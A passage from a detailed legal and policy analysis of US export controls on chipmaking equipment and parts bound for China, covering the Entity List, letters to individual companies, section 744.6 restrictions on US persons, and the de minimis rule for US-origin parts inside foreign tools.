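The warning about familiar designs is probably the most useful for subsystems. Many toolmakers order standard parts with small changes, such as an unusual flange or connector. Such a change doesn't affect the Californian gate valve's classification, but it does identify the customer. If a recently founded company orders a flange pattern the supplier designed for a listed toolmaker, the supplier has good reason to think the new company has taken over the listed company's work, and has to resolve that doubt before shipping.

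None of these signs proves a violation. A process engineer can, for example, leave a listed company for a legitimate job elsewhere. The seller has to inquire and keep a record of the answers. If doubts remain, it should decline the sale or take the matter to BIS.

### Buyers on the Entity List

The Entity List makes much of this investigation unnecessary. For most listed Chinese chip companies, a licence is required whatever the part's classification or the order's purpose. The requirement applies when the listed company is the buyer, the end user or a party that receives the goods along the way, even if the order goes through an unlisted dealer.

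The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a Chinese lithography company, on the Entity List in December 2022. Two years later it added 140 entities, including the toolmakers Naura, Piotech and SiCarrier. BIS said it listed some of them to impair the making of advanced-node chips and others to impair their ability to produce chipmaking equipment and related items. In September 2025 it listed two more Chinese companies, GMC Semiconductor Technology and Jicun Semiconductor Technology, for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for plants belonging to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker.

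BIS's December 2024 changes largely reversed the relief that suppliers of EAR99 parts received in October 2023, but only for sales to companies that BIS named. Exporters can check a name in seconds, and they don't need a license to sell ordinary goods to a small Chinese toolmaker that BIS has no interest in. But a company can set up a new subsidiary faster than BIS can list it.

#### The rule on affiliates

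A listing covers the legal entity that BIS names, but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS tried to close this gap by extending the restrictions to any company in which listed parties held a combined stake of 50% or more, directly or indirectly. If one listed toolmaker held 30% of a components company and another held 25%, the components company would have come under the restrictions without being listed itself.

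The 50% Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it as part of a trade truce with China. As of December 2026 it is still suspended, and it will return after 10 January 2027 unless BIS acts again. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) describes the latest extension as giving the truce more time. BIS left the comments it had received on the rule for later rulemaking.

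Until then, an unlisted subsidiary that is majority-owned by a listed toolmaker can buy an EAR99 valve without a licence, provided the seller does not know, or have reason to know, that the valve is going to the parent. That condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the subsidiary may have a plausible business of its own. An item on the Commerce Control List, such as the generator, still needs a licence if the subsidiary makes chipmaking equipment.

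Diplomacy has also begun to affect additions to the list. Li (2026), in *US delays DeepSeek blacklist, exposing AI export-control dilemma*, reported in June that the United States had held back from listing the AI company DeepSeek, the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other entities. Because the system leaves most EAR99 parts unrestricted and relies on the list to catch important buyers, its effectiveness depends on the government's willingness to keep adding names, which has been limited in 2026.

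### Letters to individual companies

BIS can also tell a company in a letter, which exporters call an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular shipment or customer. Section 744.23 allows BIS to do this for any item subject to the EAR when it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in a use the section covers. BIS can give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days. A company that hasn't received a letter still has to comply with the ordinary controls.

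Karen Freifeld reported for Reuters in April 2026 that the Commerce Department had sent letters to at least a handful of companies about two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA were believed to be among the recipients. The letters covered tools and other materials for Fab 6 in Shanghai and for a plant called 8a, thought to be under construction. The website of Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, listed Fab 6 as a 28/22-nanometre plant. Reuters' sources said Huali was developing a 7-nanometre process there with help from SiCarrier and planned to start production by the end of the year.

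BIS can issue a letter faster than a rule, and can use it to keep machines out of a plant before the chip-plant control clearly applies. That control covers a plant where production of advanced-node chips "occurs", and it is hard to say that production occurs in a building still under construction or in one where engineers are only developing a process.

But a letter binds only the company that receives it. A small valve company in California that gets no letter has to judge the Hua Hong plant from public information. The website points to older chips, but the Reuters report points to 7-nanometre ones. A company that had read the report would struggle to claim later that it had no reason to know. Press coverage of a letter can therefore extend its effect to suppliers that BIS never wrote to, though how far is uncertain.

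Restrictions imposed by letter sometimes become general rules, as those in the 2022 letters to Lam, Applied Materials and KLA did. Freifeld notes that under the Trump administration this has not always happened, which leaves competitors under different restrictions for as long as the letters last. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the Hua Hong letters but told Reuters that they also had to cover shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries to have any effect.

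An earlier case supports his claim. In February 2026, Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252.5 million to settle BIS's allegations that they had reexported controlled chipmaking equipment to a restricted Chinese company without authorisation. *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), a client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, says BIS cited evidence of active evasion after a 2020 letter from the agency, and ranks the penalty among the agency's largest.

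### One valve, four buyers

The results below compare sales of the Californian company's stainless-steel gate valve, which is EAR99, with sales of a 3B991 generator to the same four hypothetical customers in China. They assume that BIS has sent no letter and that the seller has found no warning signs.

| Buyer | EAR99 gate valve | 3B991 generator |
|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker on the Entity List | Licence, usually with a presumption of denial | Licence, usually with a presumption of denial |
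| Unlisted Chinese toolmaker | No licence | Licence, generally with a presumption of denial |
| Unlisted Chinese plant making older chips | No licence | No licence if the seller knows what the plant makes; otherwise a licence |
| Foreign-owned plant in China | Licence if the plant makes advanced-node chips, with a presumption of approval for most owners | Licence if the plant makes advanced-node chips or the seller doesn't know, with a presumption of approval for most owners |

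A supplier needs a licence to sell a valve to a listed toolmaker, whether the toolmaker wants it for an etch tool, a solar-cell machine or its own laboratory. The requirement depends on the buyer, so it applies even if a coating company nearby can buy the same valve without a licence.

**The unlisted toolmaker.** From October 2022 until the 2023 rule took effect in November of that year, the valve needed a licence for this buyer too. Now it doesn't, even if the toolmaker is about to put it into a 3B001 etcher. (Americans who help the toolmaker in other ways may still come under the separate limits on US persons.)

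The chip-plant control may apply to the valve if the seller knows that the finished etcher is going to an advanced chip plant. That control covers any item that the seller knows will be "used in" making advanced-node chips, and the valve will be working inside a tool that makes them. The seller could argue that the plant is using the Chinese etcher, and that the valve has become part of it. This argument has some support, because the toolmaking control mentions items "subsequently incorporated" into something else and the chip-plant control does not. But it is a weak basis for a shipment, and a seller that knows the final destination should get BIS's view.

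A sale to a plant that makes older chips is the simplest kind, as long as the plant is what it appears to be. The seller should check whether the building connects to one that makes advanced chips and whether the plant's other orders fit the process it says it uses.

If the plant is on the Entity List, the valve generally needs a licence whatever the plant makes. In December 2024, BIS created an exception for listed plants that are not currently making advanced-node chips, but it made only one plant eligible at the time. A supplier has to notify BIS 45 days before shipping under the exception, and can't use it to maintain or repair the more sensitive machines the plant already has. The exception could therefore cover a valve for an ordinary etcher, but not the same valve as a spare for a 3B993 etcher.

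The chip-plant control also covers foreign-owned plants. A Korean company's plant in China that makes flash memory with more than 128 layers needs a licence for the valve, just as a Chinese company's plant would. The Korean company's plant is more likely to get one, because BIS starts from a presumption of approval for Korean companies.

Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China used to receive American equipment under a "validated end user" programme, which spared their suppliers from applying for a licence for each shipment. BIS withdrew that status at the end of 2025 and gave the companies annual approvals for 2026 instead. A valve supplier needs to ask the plant whether its current approval covers spare parts and when it expires.

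## Support by US persons

The controls based on lists, uses and buyers apply only to items that are subject to the EAR. A Swiss valve made without American parts or technology is normally outside all of them. But an American who approves the valve's shipment to an advanced Chinese chip plant, delivers it, or services it there may need a licence under section 744.6 of the EAR. That section's chip provisions regulate what people and companies do, and they cover only items that are *not* subject to the EAR.

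### A weapons rule extended to chips

Section 744.6 began as a rule about weapons. The Export Control Reform Act directs the president to control what US persons do in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended the EAR in January 2021 to carry this out. For those purposes, "support" includes any contract, service or job that the person knows may assist the weapons programme or intelligence service.

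The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also notify US persons that a particular activity could amount to such support and therefore needs a licence. It used this power for chips in October 2022. It cited the link between advanced chips and weapons, as well as China's deliberate mixing of civilian and military industry, which often leaves US persons unable to tell what a plant's chips are for. BIS therefore required a licence even when they didn't know the chips' final use.

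The original text prohibited three activities without a licence: shipping an item (including sending it electronically or transferring it within China), facilitating a shipment, and servicing an item. Each prohibition applied in three situations, which made nine paragraphs in all:

- Advanced plant: the person knew that the item would help to develop or produce chips at a plant in China that made advanced-node chips.
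- Unknown plant: the item was for a chip plant in China, the person didn't know whether the plant made advanced-node chips, and the item matched an entry for equipment, materials, software or technology in Category 3 of the control list.
- Listed equipment: the item matched 3B090 or the related software and technology entries, whatever its use and whoever the buyer.

An item that is not subject to the EAR has no US classification, so a US person has to compare the item's specifications with the entries on the Commerce Control List.

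BIS allowed no licence exceptions. It reviewed applications in much the same way as those for the newly listed equipment, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned plants. It estimated that the provision on shipments to advanced plants would lead to five extra licence applications a year.

### The withdrawals of October 2022

BIS released the rule on 7 October, and the restrictions on US persons took effect on 12 October. Han and Ke's *Major US fab toolmakers withdrawing staff from China plants* reports that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA began withdrawing engineers and other staff from Chinese chip plants that same day. The best-documented case is Yangtze Memory, China's leading maker of flash memory. KLA and Lam were pulling out dozens of support staff and pausing upgrades to their tools there, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese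 Memory Chip Maker*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

It is less clear that section 744.6 caused the pullback. TTNews' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*, a Bloomberg story, notes that BIS had also just put Yangtze Memory on its unverified list, which restricts purchases of American technology. Many of the three companies' tools were subject to the EAR anyway, so the new end-use control in section 744.23 restricted the parts and repair instructions their engineers would have needed. The same story quotes a source who expected Yangtze Memory to keep some production lines running with stockpiled components.

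ASML is a better test because it is a Dutch company. Its US management emailed employees in the United States, telling them to stop serving, shipping to or supporting any customer in China, directly or indirectly, while it worked out which plants the rule affected. investingLive's *Chip gear-maker ASML tells US employees to stop working with customers* (2022) reported on 12 October that the instruction covered American citizens, green card holders and foreign nationals living in the United States. Monique Mols, ASML's head of corporate communications, confirmed the email to Koc (2022), a Bloomberg reporter, and called the step precautionary. *Tech war*, a South China Morning Post article by Pan, Cao and Qu, also cites a source who confirmed the memo.

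ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, expected the total indirect effect of the US measures to be around 5% of the company's order backlog, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported on 19 October. Applied Materials estimated that month that the new regulations would cut its sales for the quarter by about $400 million, plus or minus $150 million, to roughly $6.4 billion, according to S&P Global. Neither estimate separates the effect of the restrictions on US persons from that of the restrictions on goods. S&P Global also reported that KLA had stopped servicing production lines for advanced chips in China.

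Americans working directly for Chinese chip companies were also affected, though there is less evidence of this. Evertiq, an electronics news site, repeated a claim by the research firm IDTechEx that American staff at Yangtze Memory, CXMT and other Chinese chip organisations had reportedly resigned one after another.

### Who and what the rule covers

Several news reports that month described the rule as a ban on Chinese companies employing Americans without a licence. The rule was narrower than that, but BIS did not explain how much narrower until 28 October, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022). A US person, for this purpose, is any of the following:

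- an American citizen, a permanent resident, or a protected individual such as a refugee, anywhere in the world;
- a company or other organisation formed under US law, including its foreign branches;
- anyone who is in the United States.

ASML's email included foreign nationals because anyone in the United States counts as a US person. A Dutch engineer, for example, is a US person while working in Connecticut and stops being one after returning to the Netherlands.

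The guidance also reduced "support" to three covered activities. A US person needs a licence to:

1. authorise the shipment, transmission or in-country transfer of a covered item;
2. carry out the delivery;
3. service the item, which includes maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing it.

The rule does not cover clerical work. An assistant who books the freight or prepares the invoice after someone else has approved the shipment needs no licence, unless there is evidence that the assistant knew of a violation. The guidance also excluded development and production work not directly related to supplying or servicing specific items for advanced plants. On that reading, an American who designs a manufacturing process at a Chinese chipmaker is probably outside the rule, but one who also repairs the plant's Japanese etch tools is covered.

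The law firm ArentFox Schiff complained in *Just the Facts* that it would have been helpful to know about the clerical exclusion on 7 October, or at least by 12 October. The complaint is fair, because ASML had told staff not to support Chinese customers even indirectly, and some of that work was presumably never covered by the rule. BIS later added the three activities and the clerical exclusion to section 744.6.

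In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that whether it would presume a company's American executives had facilitated a prohibited sale would depend on each executive's role and on what the executive knew or should have known. American executives need a licence if their oversight involves deciding on restricted shipments. A company that keeps information from them to avoid the rule may be violating the EAR.

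### The changes of 2023 and 2024

BIS rewrote the chip provisions in October 2023, cutting them from nine paragraphs to three, and has amended them several times since. The right-hand column below follows *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* as of August 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online version of federal regulations.

| | October 2022 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Destinations | China (and Macau from January 2023) | Macau and all of Country Group D:5 |
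| Chip plants | Any in China | Those of companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's, in Macau or a D:5 country |
| Listed equipment | 3B090 | Most advanced-chip paragraphs of 3B001, and inspection tools for extreme-ultraviolet masks in 3B002 |
| Installing a tool | Not mentioned | Counts as servicing |
| Servicing listed equipment at a plant that makes no advanced-node chips | Licence | No licence under the listed-equipment provision |
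| Packaging and testing chips | No exclusion in the text | Outside the two chip-plant provisions if the work doesn't change the chip's technology level |
| Individuals working for US or partner-country companies | Covered | Generally excluded |

BIS shortened the list of equipment in December 2024 by moving some tools from 3B001 to 3B993. An American no longer needs a licence under section 744.6 to ship a foreign-made annealing tool of the reclassified kind to a Chinese plant known to make only older chips. The American would still need one to ship the tool to an advanced plant, because the provision on advanced plants covers any item.

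The wording on chip plants appears to be aimed at Chinese-owned plants. Read literally, it might also cover a Korean company's subsidiary in China if the subsidiary has its own headquarters there.

#### The exclusion for employees

The most important change for foreign suppliers, in force since 17 November 2023, frees many individuals from the chip provisions altogether. An American doesn't need a licence if these conditions are met:

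- the American is employed by, or working on behalf of, a company headquartered in the United States or in Country Group A:5 or A:6, which include Japan, Germany and Switzerland;
- no company headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of that employer.

A freelance American consultant needs a licence to repair a tool at an advanced Chinese plant if the client is a Chinese toolmaker, but not if it is a Japanese one.

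The exclusion covers people and not companies, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirms in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023). An American company that services a foreign-made tool at an advanced plant therefore needs a licence, even though the exclusion covers the engineer it sends. The US subsidiary of a Japanese toolmaker also needs one, because the subsidiary is formed under US law. BIS explained that the exclusion was meant to end discrimination against Americans who work for companies from allied countries.

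The exclusion also leaves the older prohibitions in place. An American at a Swiss company still needs a licence to support a Chinese military-intelligence body or a weapons programme that section 744.6 covers.

Applications involving China generally face a presumption of denial, as they do under section 744.23. They are reviewed case by case if an item outside the chip provisions performs the same function.

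### Three cases

#### An American engineer at a Japanese toolmaker

Suppose an American engineer who lives in Japan and works for a Japanese toolmaker flies to Shanghai to repair an etch tool that is not subject to the EAR at a Chinese company's advanced plant. Between October 2022 and November 2023, the repair required a licence because it involved servicing an item at an advanced plant. It no longer does, provided that no Chinese company owns a majority of the toolmaker.

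The engineer may still need a licence to supply parts or share technical knowledge. If the replacement part comes from California, section 744.23 requires a licence for it, and would even if the engineer were Japanese. The section also requires a licence for repair instructions that are subject to the EAR, even if they are classified as EAR99. BIS has warned Americans that technology they acquired in the United States remains regulated when they pass it on to Chinese nationals. An engineer who trained at an American company and explains its methods to the plant's technicians could therefore need a licence for the explanation but not for the repair.

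The result also changes if the toolmaker sends the engineer from its Texas subsidiary. The exclusion still covers the engineer, but the subsidiary is a US person and would be servicing the tool. The toolmaker would do better to run the job from Japan without involving the subsidiary.

#### An American manager at a Swiss valve maker

The manager works in Switzerland and approves a shipment of standard gate valves to a Chinese company that builds etch tools. The valves are Swiss and not subject to the EAR. Approving a shipment is one of the three covered activities, but the manager is excluded because their employer is headquartered in Switzerland.

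If a Chinese group bought a majority of the valve maker, the manager would lose the exclusion, but this shipment would probably still not need a licence. Section 744.6 has no equivalent of the toolmaking control in section 744.23. The chip-plant provisions in section 744.6 concern items used to make chips, and its listed-equipment provision covers items that match the named entries, which a standard valve doesn't. The answer is less certain for a valve designed solely for a 3B001 etcher, because 3B001 also covers specially designed components. It is also less certain for a standard valve that the manager knows will end up in an etcher at an advanced plant.

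A commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about almost exactly this situation, in which an American ships foreign items to China for making chip equipment. BIS answered in 2023 that a licence might be necessary, depending on the item's classification and specific use. It also warned that foreign persons who do this, or direct Americans to do it, could be added to the Entity List. The Swiss company therefore has reason to be cautious whether or not the manager is a US person.

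#### A US company's remote diagnosis of a generator

A company in Colorado has a contract to support a plasma generator in a Chinese plant. Its technician reads the generator's data over the internet and tells the plant which component to replace. The generator came from a German factory and is not subject to the EAR.

If the plant is Chinese-owned and makes advanced-node chips, the company almost certainly needs a licence. The exclusion for employees of American companies covers the technician but not the company itself. The company would have a weak case for saying that diagnosis is not servicing, even though nobody in Colorado touches the machine, because the EAR elsewhere explain maintenance as "checking", which fairly describes the technician's work. The advice is also likely to be technology subject to the EAR, which would need a licence under section 744.23. Sending the plant a published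 manual would be different, because the EAR do not generally cover published information.

The diagnosis normally needs no licence at a plant known to make only older chips. If the company doesn't know what the plant makes, the diagnosis needs a licence when the generator matches a Category 3 entry, such as 3B991, but not when it would be EAR99.

If the generator had been made in Colorado, the chip provisions of section 744.6 would not apply, because the item would be subject to the EAR. The repair advice would still need a licence under section 744.23 if it were for an advanced plant.

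### Whether companies can staff around the rule

These provisions give BIS authority over the American who handles the Swiss valve, but not over the valve itself. If the people who approve, deliver and service the valve are all Swiss and outside the United States, and no American company takes part, section 744.6 doesn't apply to anyone in the transaction. A foreign supplier can therefore avoid the rule by giving its Chinese accounts to non-American staff. BIS largely accepts this. In its 2023 answers, it told Americans at multinational companies that compliance may involve "simply excluding themselves" from restricted activities.

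BIS said that clerical staff who refer business to non-US persons are not engaged in facilitation when they are carrying out someone else's decision. It gave no such assurance for an American sales director who negotiates a deal and then asks a German colleague to sign it. The safe course is for the director to withdraw from the deal before any decisions about it have to be made.

Reassigning staff also takes time, because experienced service engineers are hard to replace at short notice. Within days, ASML stopped its US employees from supporting Chinese customers. But this difficulty applies only to the first few months. Most of the engineers who service foreign tools in China are Chinese, according to ChinaTalk, so a foreign toolmaker with a large local workforce can manage without its US employees.

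For foreign suppliers, the objection is largely right. Before the 2023 exclusion, the rule gave a Japanese or Dutch company a reason to keep Americans away from its Chinese business, or not to hire them, while the same tools still reached the same plants. BIS acknowledged this disincentive when it created the exclusion, and said that close allies had, or might establish, appropriate controls of their own. The exclusion does not require such controls, so an American can service a tool for a company from any A:5 or A:6 country, even one that does not restrict servicing. A servicing ban proposed in Congress would go further.

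The US-person controls are harder for American companies to avoid, because an American company remains a US person whichever employees handle the work. A subsidiary formed under foreign law is not a US person, but its parent in California is, and the parent comes under section 744.6 if it authorises the subsidiary's shipments. To stay outside the section, the parent would have to leave those decisions to managers abroad, which would be difficult for a company that runs its sales and engineering from headquarters.

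Chinese companies can't use the employee exclusion either. For approving, delivering and servicing covered equipment, a Chinese chipmaker or toolmaker loses access to people who trained at Applied Materials or Lam and hold American passports or green cards. This is probably where section 744.6 still has the most effect. The company can keep Americans on for other work, and it can hire Taiwanese, Korean or Japanese engineers in their place.

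## US-origin parts inside Japanese and European tools

A plasma generator made in Colorado remains subject to the EAR even when it is in a Japanese warehouse. If a Japanese toolmaker builds the generator into an etch tool and sells the tool to China, the generator usually does not make the tool subject to the EAR. It does so only if controlled US-origin content exceeds a set share of the tool's value, or if BIS has set that share at zero for that kind of tool.

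The general rule on US content is the de minimis rule, which BIS (2008) described as limiting US jurisdiction over foreign products that contain only a small proportion, by value, of sensitive American components. Products with a larger proportion stay subject to the EAR, so that buyers can't get around the controls by ordering restricted American goods inside a foreign machine.

### The formula

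The toolmaker works out a percentage:

*share = (fair market value of the controlled US-origin parts ÷ fair market value of the foreign-made item) × 100*

The ordinary de minimis level for China and Macau is 25%, and a tool with exactly 25% controlled US-origin content is still outside the EAR. The level is 10% for Country Groups E:1 and E:2, which include Iran and North Korea.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidelines, a part is valued at its fair market price in the country where the toolmaker builds the tool, which is normally what the toolmaker paid for it. The tool is valued at its fair market price in the market where the toolmaker sells it. That price includes the toolmaker's engineering, labour and profit as well as non-American parts, which all lower the American share. If the buyer and seller belong to the same group and have agreed a price below the market, the toolmaker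 has to use the price an unrelated customer would pay. The toolmaker can't reduce either value for depreciation.

A US part counts as "incorporated" in a foreign tool only if it meets three conditions:

- the tool needs the part in order to function;
- the toolmaker customarily includes the part when it sells the tool;
- the part travels with the tool.

A spare generator packed in the same crate probably does not meet the first condition. It remains a separate US-origin item, so the toolmaker has to check whether it needs its own licence.

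Software follows a different rule. The toolmaker can treat American software that runs the machine as part of the machine only if the software is EAR99 or controlled solely for anti-terrorism reasons. It has to assess any other American software separately, however small its value. American technology used to design or build the machine doesn't enter the calculation, although it can matter under the foreign direct product rules.

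Companies do not have to calculate the US-origin share of a tool that would need no licence for China anyway, such as an ordinary 3B991 etcher going to an unlisted plant that makes only older chips. The share matters when the buyer is on the Entity List or the plant makes advanced-node chips, because then almost anything subject to the EAR needs a licence.

### Which American parts count

The formula's numerator includes only the American parts that would need a licence if shipped separately to the tool's destination. DLA Piper's *Subject to the EAR* (2021) gives the example of a German router bound for China that contains a $200 American chip classified under 3A001, several American chips under 3A991 and an EAR99 power supply. Only the 3A001 chip needs a licence for China, so a $1,000 router has 20% controlled content and stays outside the EAR.

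Whether a US-origin part counts as controlled content can depend on the destination. DLA Piper points out that even the American carpeting in an aircraft going to Syria counted, because nearly everything subject to the EAR needed a licence for Syria.

Applied to the parts classified earlier, the test gives these results for a tool going to China:

| US-origin part | Classification | Counts towards the 25%? |
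|---|---|---|
| Stainless-steel gate valve | EAR99 | No |
| Generator that ordinary etchers also use | 3B991 | No |
| 12-element chuck made only for a 3B993 tool | 3B993 | No, because the licence requirement depends on the buyer and the use |
| 24-element chuck made only for a controlled etch tool | 3B001 | Yes |
| Typical capacitance pressure gauge | 2B230 | Yes |

The generator and the valve, the parts people usually mean by American technology in a foreign tool, therefore do not count as controlled US content in their standard forms. A much cheaper gauge does, because it falls under a nuclear entry on the export control list.

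The regulation lets a toolmaker disregard content that could ship under License Exception GBS, but it names no other exception, and GBS is not available for China. DLA Piper describes the rule more broadly, writing that a toolmaker may disregard content that could ship under a published licence exception. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* define controlled content as items that require a licence or a licence exception. A toolmaker would be wise to follow BIS and count parts that need an exception.

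#### Buyers and uses

The Entity List and the end-use controls do not make content "controlled". Under BIS's guidelines, exporters should not use Part 744 of the EAR to identify controlled content, and Part 744 contains the Entity List requirements as well as the chip-plant and toolmaking controls. A Colorado supplier needs a licence to sell a 3B991 generator to a listed Chinese chipmaker, but the same generator does not count towards the controlled share of a Japanese tool shipped to that chipmaker.

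The licence requirement for advanced-chip equipment in 3B001 is in Part 742 and depends on the destination, so it does make content controlled. (The guidelines refer exporters to the general country chart and to Part 746, and don't mention the special provisions for Macau and Country Group D:5. But the basic test is whether the part would need a licence for the destination, and a 3B001 chuck plainly would.)

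Listing a buyer does not make the US content in a tool controlled, which leaves a large gap for listed buyers. If it did, every US-origin part, down to the bolts, would count toward the de minimis threshold whenever the buyer was listed. A toolmaker would have to trace the origin of thousands of cheap parts, and the same model could be subject to the EAR for one Chinese customer but not for another. BIS kept the simpler count and removed the threshold for the most sensitive equipment and buyers.

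The de minimis rule also does not exempt the American supplier's own shipment. When the Colorado company sends the generator to Japan, it is exporting a US-origin item and has to check the sale under the ordinary rules, whatever percentage of US content the finished tool has.

### US parts already inside a foreign subsystem

Some American parts reach a toolmaker inside a German generator or a Swiss valve controller. The toolmaker can often leave these parts out of its count of the tool's US content, under what BIS calls the second incorporation principle. BIS had long followed the principle before explaining it in an advisory opinion dated September 2009 and published in January 2010.

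When a foreign supplier builds American components into a finished product of its own, BIS calls the result a "discrete product". Under the second incorporation rule, if another foreign company then builds that product into a larger item, the American components inside it no longer count. Pillsbury's *Commerce Department Clarifies Second Incorporation Rule* quotes BIS's reason: foreign buyers typically have little or no way to find out how much American content a foreign product contains.

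Mondaq's *BIS Issues Guidance on Second Incorporation Principle Under De Minimis Rule* discusses an opinion requested by a company that asked about avionics, using the example of a foreign flight data recorder. If an aircraft manufacturer buys the recorder in an arm's-length transaction from a supplier that regularly sells it by itself, the manufacturer can leave the recorder's American components out of the aircraft's total US content. If the manufacturer helped to design the recorder for its own aircraft, or chose the components, that suggests the recorder was never a separate product, and its American components probably count towards the total.

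Chipmaking subsystems fall on both sides of this line:

- A German generator that appears in the maker's catalogue and goes to many customers is very likely a discrete product. Any controlled American component inside it drops out of the Japanese tool's calculation.
- A gas box that a contractor builds to the toolmaker's drawings, from a parts list that the toolmaker wrote, probably isn't one. The toolmaker has to count its controlled American gauges and valves.
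- A catalogue valve with a special flange is harder. The toolmaker had some say in the design, but the supplier still sells essentially the same valve to everyone else, which seems the more important fact.

According to DLA Piper, a company may be unable to treat an affiliate's product as discrete if it knows about the product's American content because the two share information. BIS also didn't define the "foreign party" that can benefit, so it is unclear whether a foreign subsidiary of an American toolmaker qualifies, according to Mondaq.

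The second-incorporation principle is weaker than an ordinary rule because it isn't in the text of the EAR, and BIS had no plans to add it. It doesn't apply to components that have no de minimis level, or to the subsystem when the supplier ships it alone. Until the second incorporation is complete, all the controlled American content in the German generator counts towards the generator's own percentage.

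### A tool and its gas unit

The prices in this example are illustrative. A Japanese toolmaker sells an ordinary 3B991 etch tool for $4,000,000 to a Chinese chip plant. The plant is on the Entity List, but it is not a Footnote 5 entity and makes only older chips. The tool contains American parts worth $900,000, or 22.5% of its price.

Most of the value of the US-origin parts is in 3B991 generators and EAR99 valves, which don't count as controlled. The controlled parts are pressure gauges under 2B230 and nickel-lined bellows valves under 2A226. They are worth $120,000, of which $70,000 is in the gas unit.

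Some months later, the plant orders a replacement gas unit, identical to the first, for $200,000.

| | Complete tool | Gas unit shipped alone |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $4,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Controlled US-origin parts | $120,000 | $70,000 |
| Controlled share | 3% | 35% |
| Subject to the EAR under the 25% rule? | No | Yes |

The tool could contain up to $1,000,000 of controlled American parts and still be outside the EAR. The toolmaker could even double the tool's total American content to $1,800,000, or 45% of the price, and the tool would stay outside the EAR as long as the added parts were standard valves and generators.

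To bring the gas unit down to the 25% limit, or $50,000 of controlled parts, the toolmaker would have to replace $20,000 worth of American gauges or valves with foreign ones, assuming the price didn't change. This is a modest redesign, and the rule gives foreign companies the strongest reason to drop an American supplier in cases like this. A toolmaker may gain a good deal by removing an American gauge from a subsystem that it also sells as a spare, but almost nothing by removing the same gauge from a complete tool with 3% controlled content.

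If a Japanese contractor makes the gas unit as a standard product and sells it to several toolmakers, the second incorporation principle lowers the tool's percentage further. The $70,000 in the gas unit no longer counts, which leaves $50,000, or 1.25%. The replacement unit remains at 35%.

The licence requirement for the gas unit then depends on the buyer and on the unit's classification, which is probably EAR99 or 3B991. This plant is on the Entity List, so the unit generally needs a licence. An unlisted plant known to make only older chips could normally buy it without one.

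### What this means for spare parts

A Chinese plant can therefore own a foreign tool that was never subject to the EAR and still depend on spares that are. How a spare fares depends on what the supplier puts in the box:

- An American generator from the toolmaker's stock in Japan is a US-origin item. It is subject to the EAR with no calculation, even if it replaces an identical generator that left Japan inside the tool.
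- A Japanese gas unit with American parts has its own percentage, and its low price makes a high one more likely.
- A Japanese valve with no American content is outside the de minimis rule altogether, though a foreign direct product rule may still apply.

For the listed plant in the example, the American generator needs a licence, although the $4,000,000 machine around it did not.

Larger replacement assemblies have an advantage because controlled American parts make up a smaller share of their price. If the toolmaker sells a complete process chamber for $1,000,000, with the gas unit attached and no other controlled American parts, the $70,000 of controlled American content is only 7% of the price. The sale is legitimate if the plant really needs a chamber. If everyone understands that the plant will remove the gas unit and discard the rest, BIS could reasonably treat the sale as a disguised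 shipment of the gas unit.

Giving spares away doesn't change the calculation either, because the formula uses fair market value. The toolmaker has to use the unit's normal price for a warranty replacement, even if the customer pays nothing.

Repair manuals need their own calculation because the 25% rule treats technology separately from goods. If a Japanese company's manual draws on controlled American technology, the company has to send BIS a one-time report on its valuation before relying on the threshold. It can go ahead if BIS hasn't contacted it within thirty days. Companies don't have to report their calculations for machines or parts.

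### Where the threshold is zero

Some chipmaking equipment has no 25% allowance. The table shows the three relevant provisions of section 734.4 as they stood in August 2026.

| Provision | Foreign-made equipment | American content | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 734.4(a)(3), from 2023 | Lithography machines in 3B993.f.1 | No particular kind named | Development or production of advanced-node logic chips |
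| 734.4(a)(8), from December 2024 | In 3B001, all of paragraphs c, d, k to n and r, plus items a.4, f.1, f.5, f.6, p.2 and p.4; in 3B002, paragraph c | A US-origin chip in Category 3, 4 or 5 of the control list | Macau or Country Group D:5 |
| 734.4(a)(9), from December 2024 | Everything else in Category 3B | A US-origin chip in Category 3, 4 or 5 of the control list | A Footnote 5 entity, or a plant in Macau or Country Group D:5 that the seller knows will use the equipment to make advanced-node logic or DRAM chips |

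#### The lithography provision

BIS introduced the first zero threshold in October 2023 for a class of deep-ultraviolet lithography machine then classified under 3B001.f.1.b.2.b and now under 3B993.

The provision doesn't apply if the country that first exported the machine has put this equipment on its own control list. According to a footnote to the regulation, Japan did so on 23 July 2023 and the Netherlands on 9 September 2024. Japanese machines were therefore exempt before the provision took effect on 17 November 2023, while Dutch machines were subject to it for almost ten months. The provision now has little effect on new machines from either country.

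#### The chip provisions

The two provisions of December 2024 depend on the tool containing a chip. One covers the most sensitive equipment, including advanced etching and deposition tools, for any buyer in China. The other covers the rest of Category 3B, including ordinary 3B991 machines, but only for particular buyers. BIS at first limited these to Footnote 5 entities and has since added advanced logic and DRAM plants, but not plants that make only flash memory.

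Neither provision sets a minimum value for US parts, so a $5 American chip in a $4,000,000 tool is enough.

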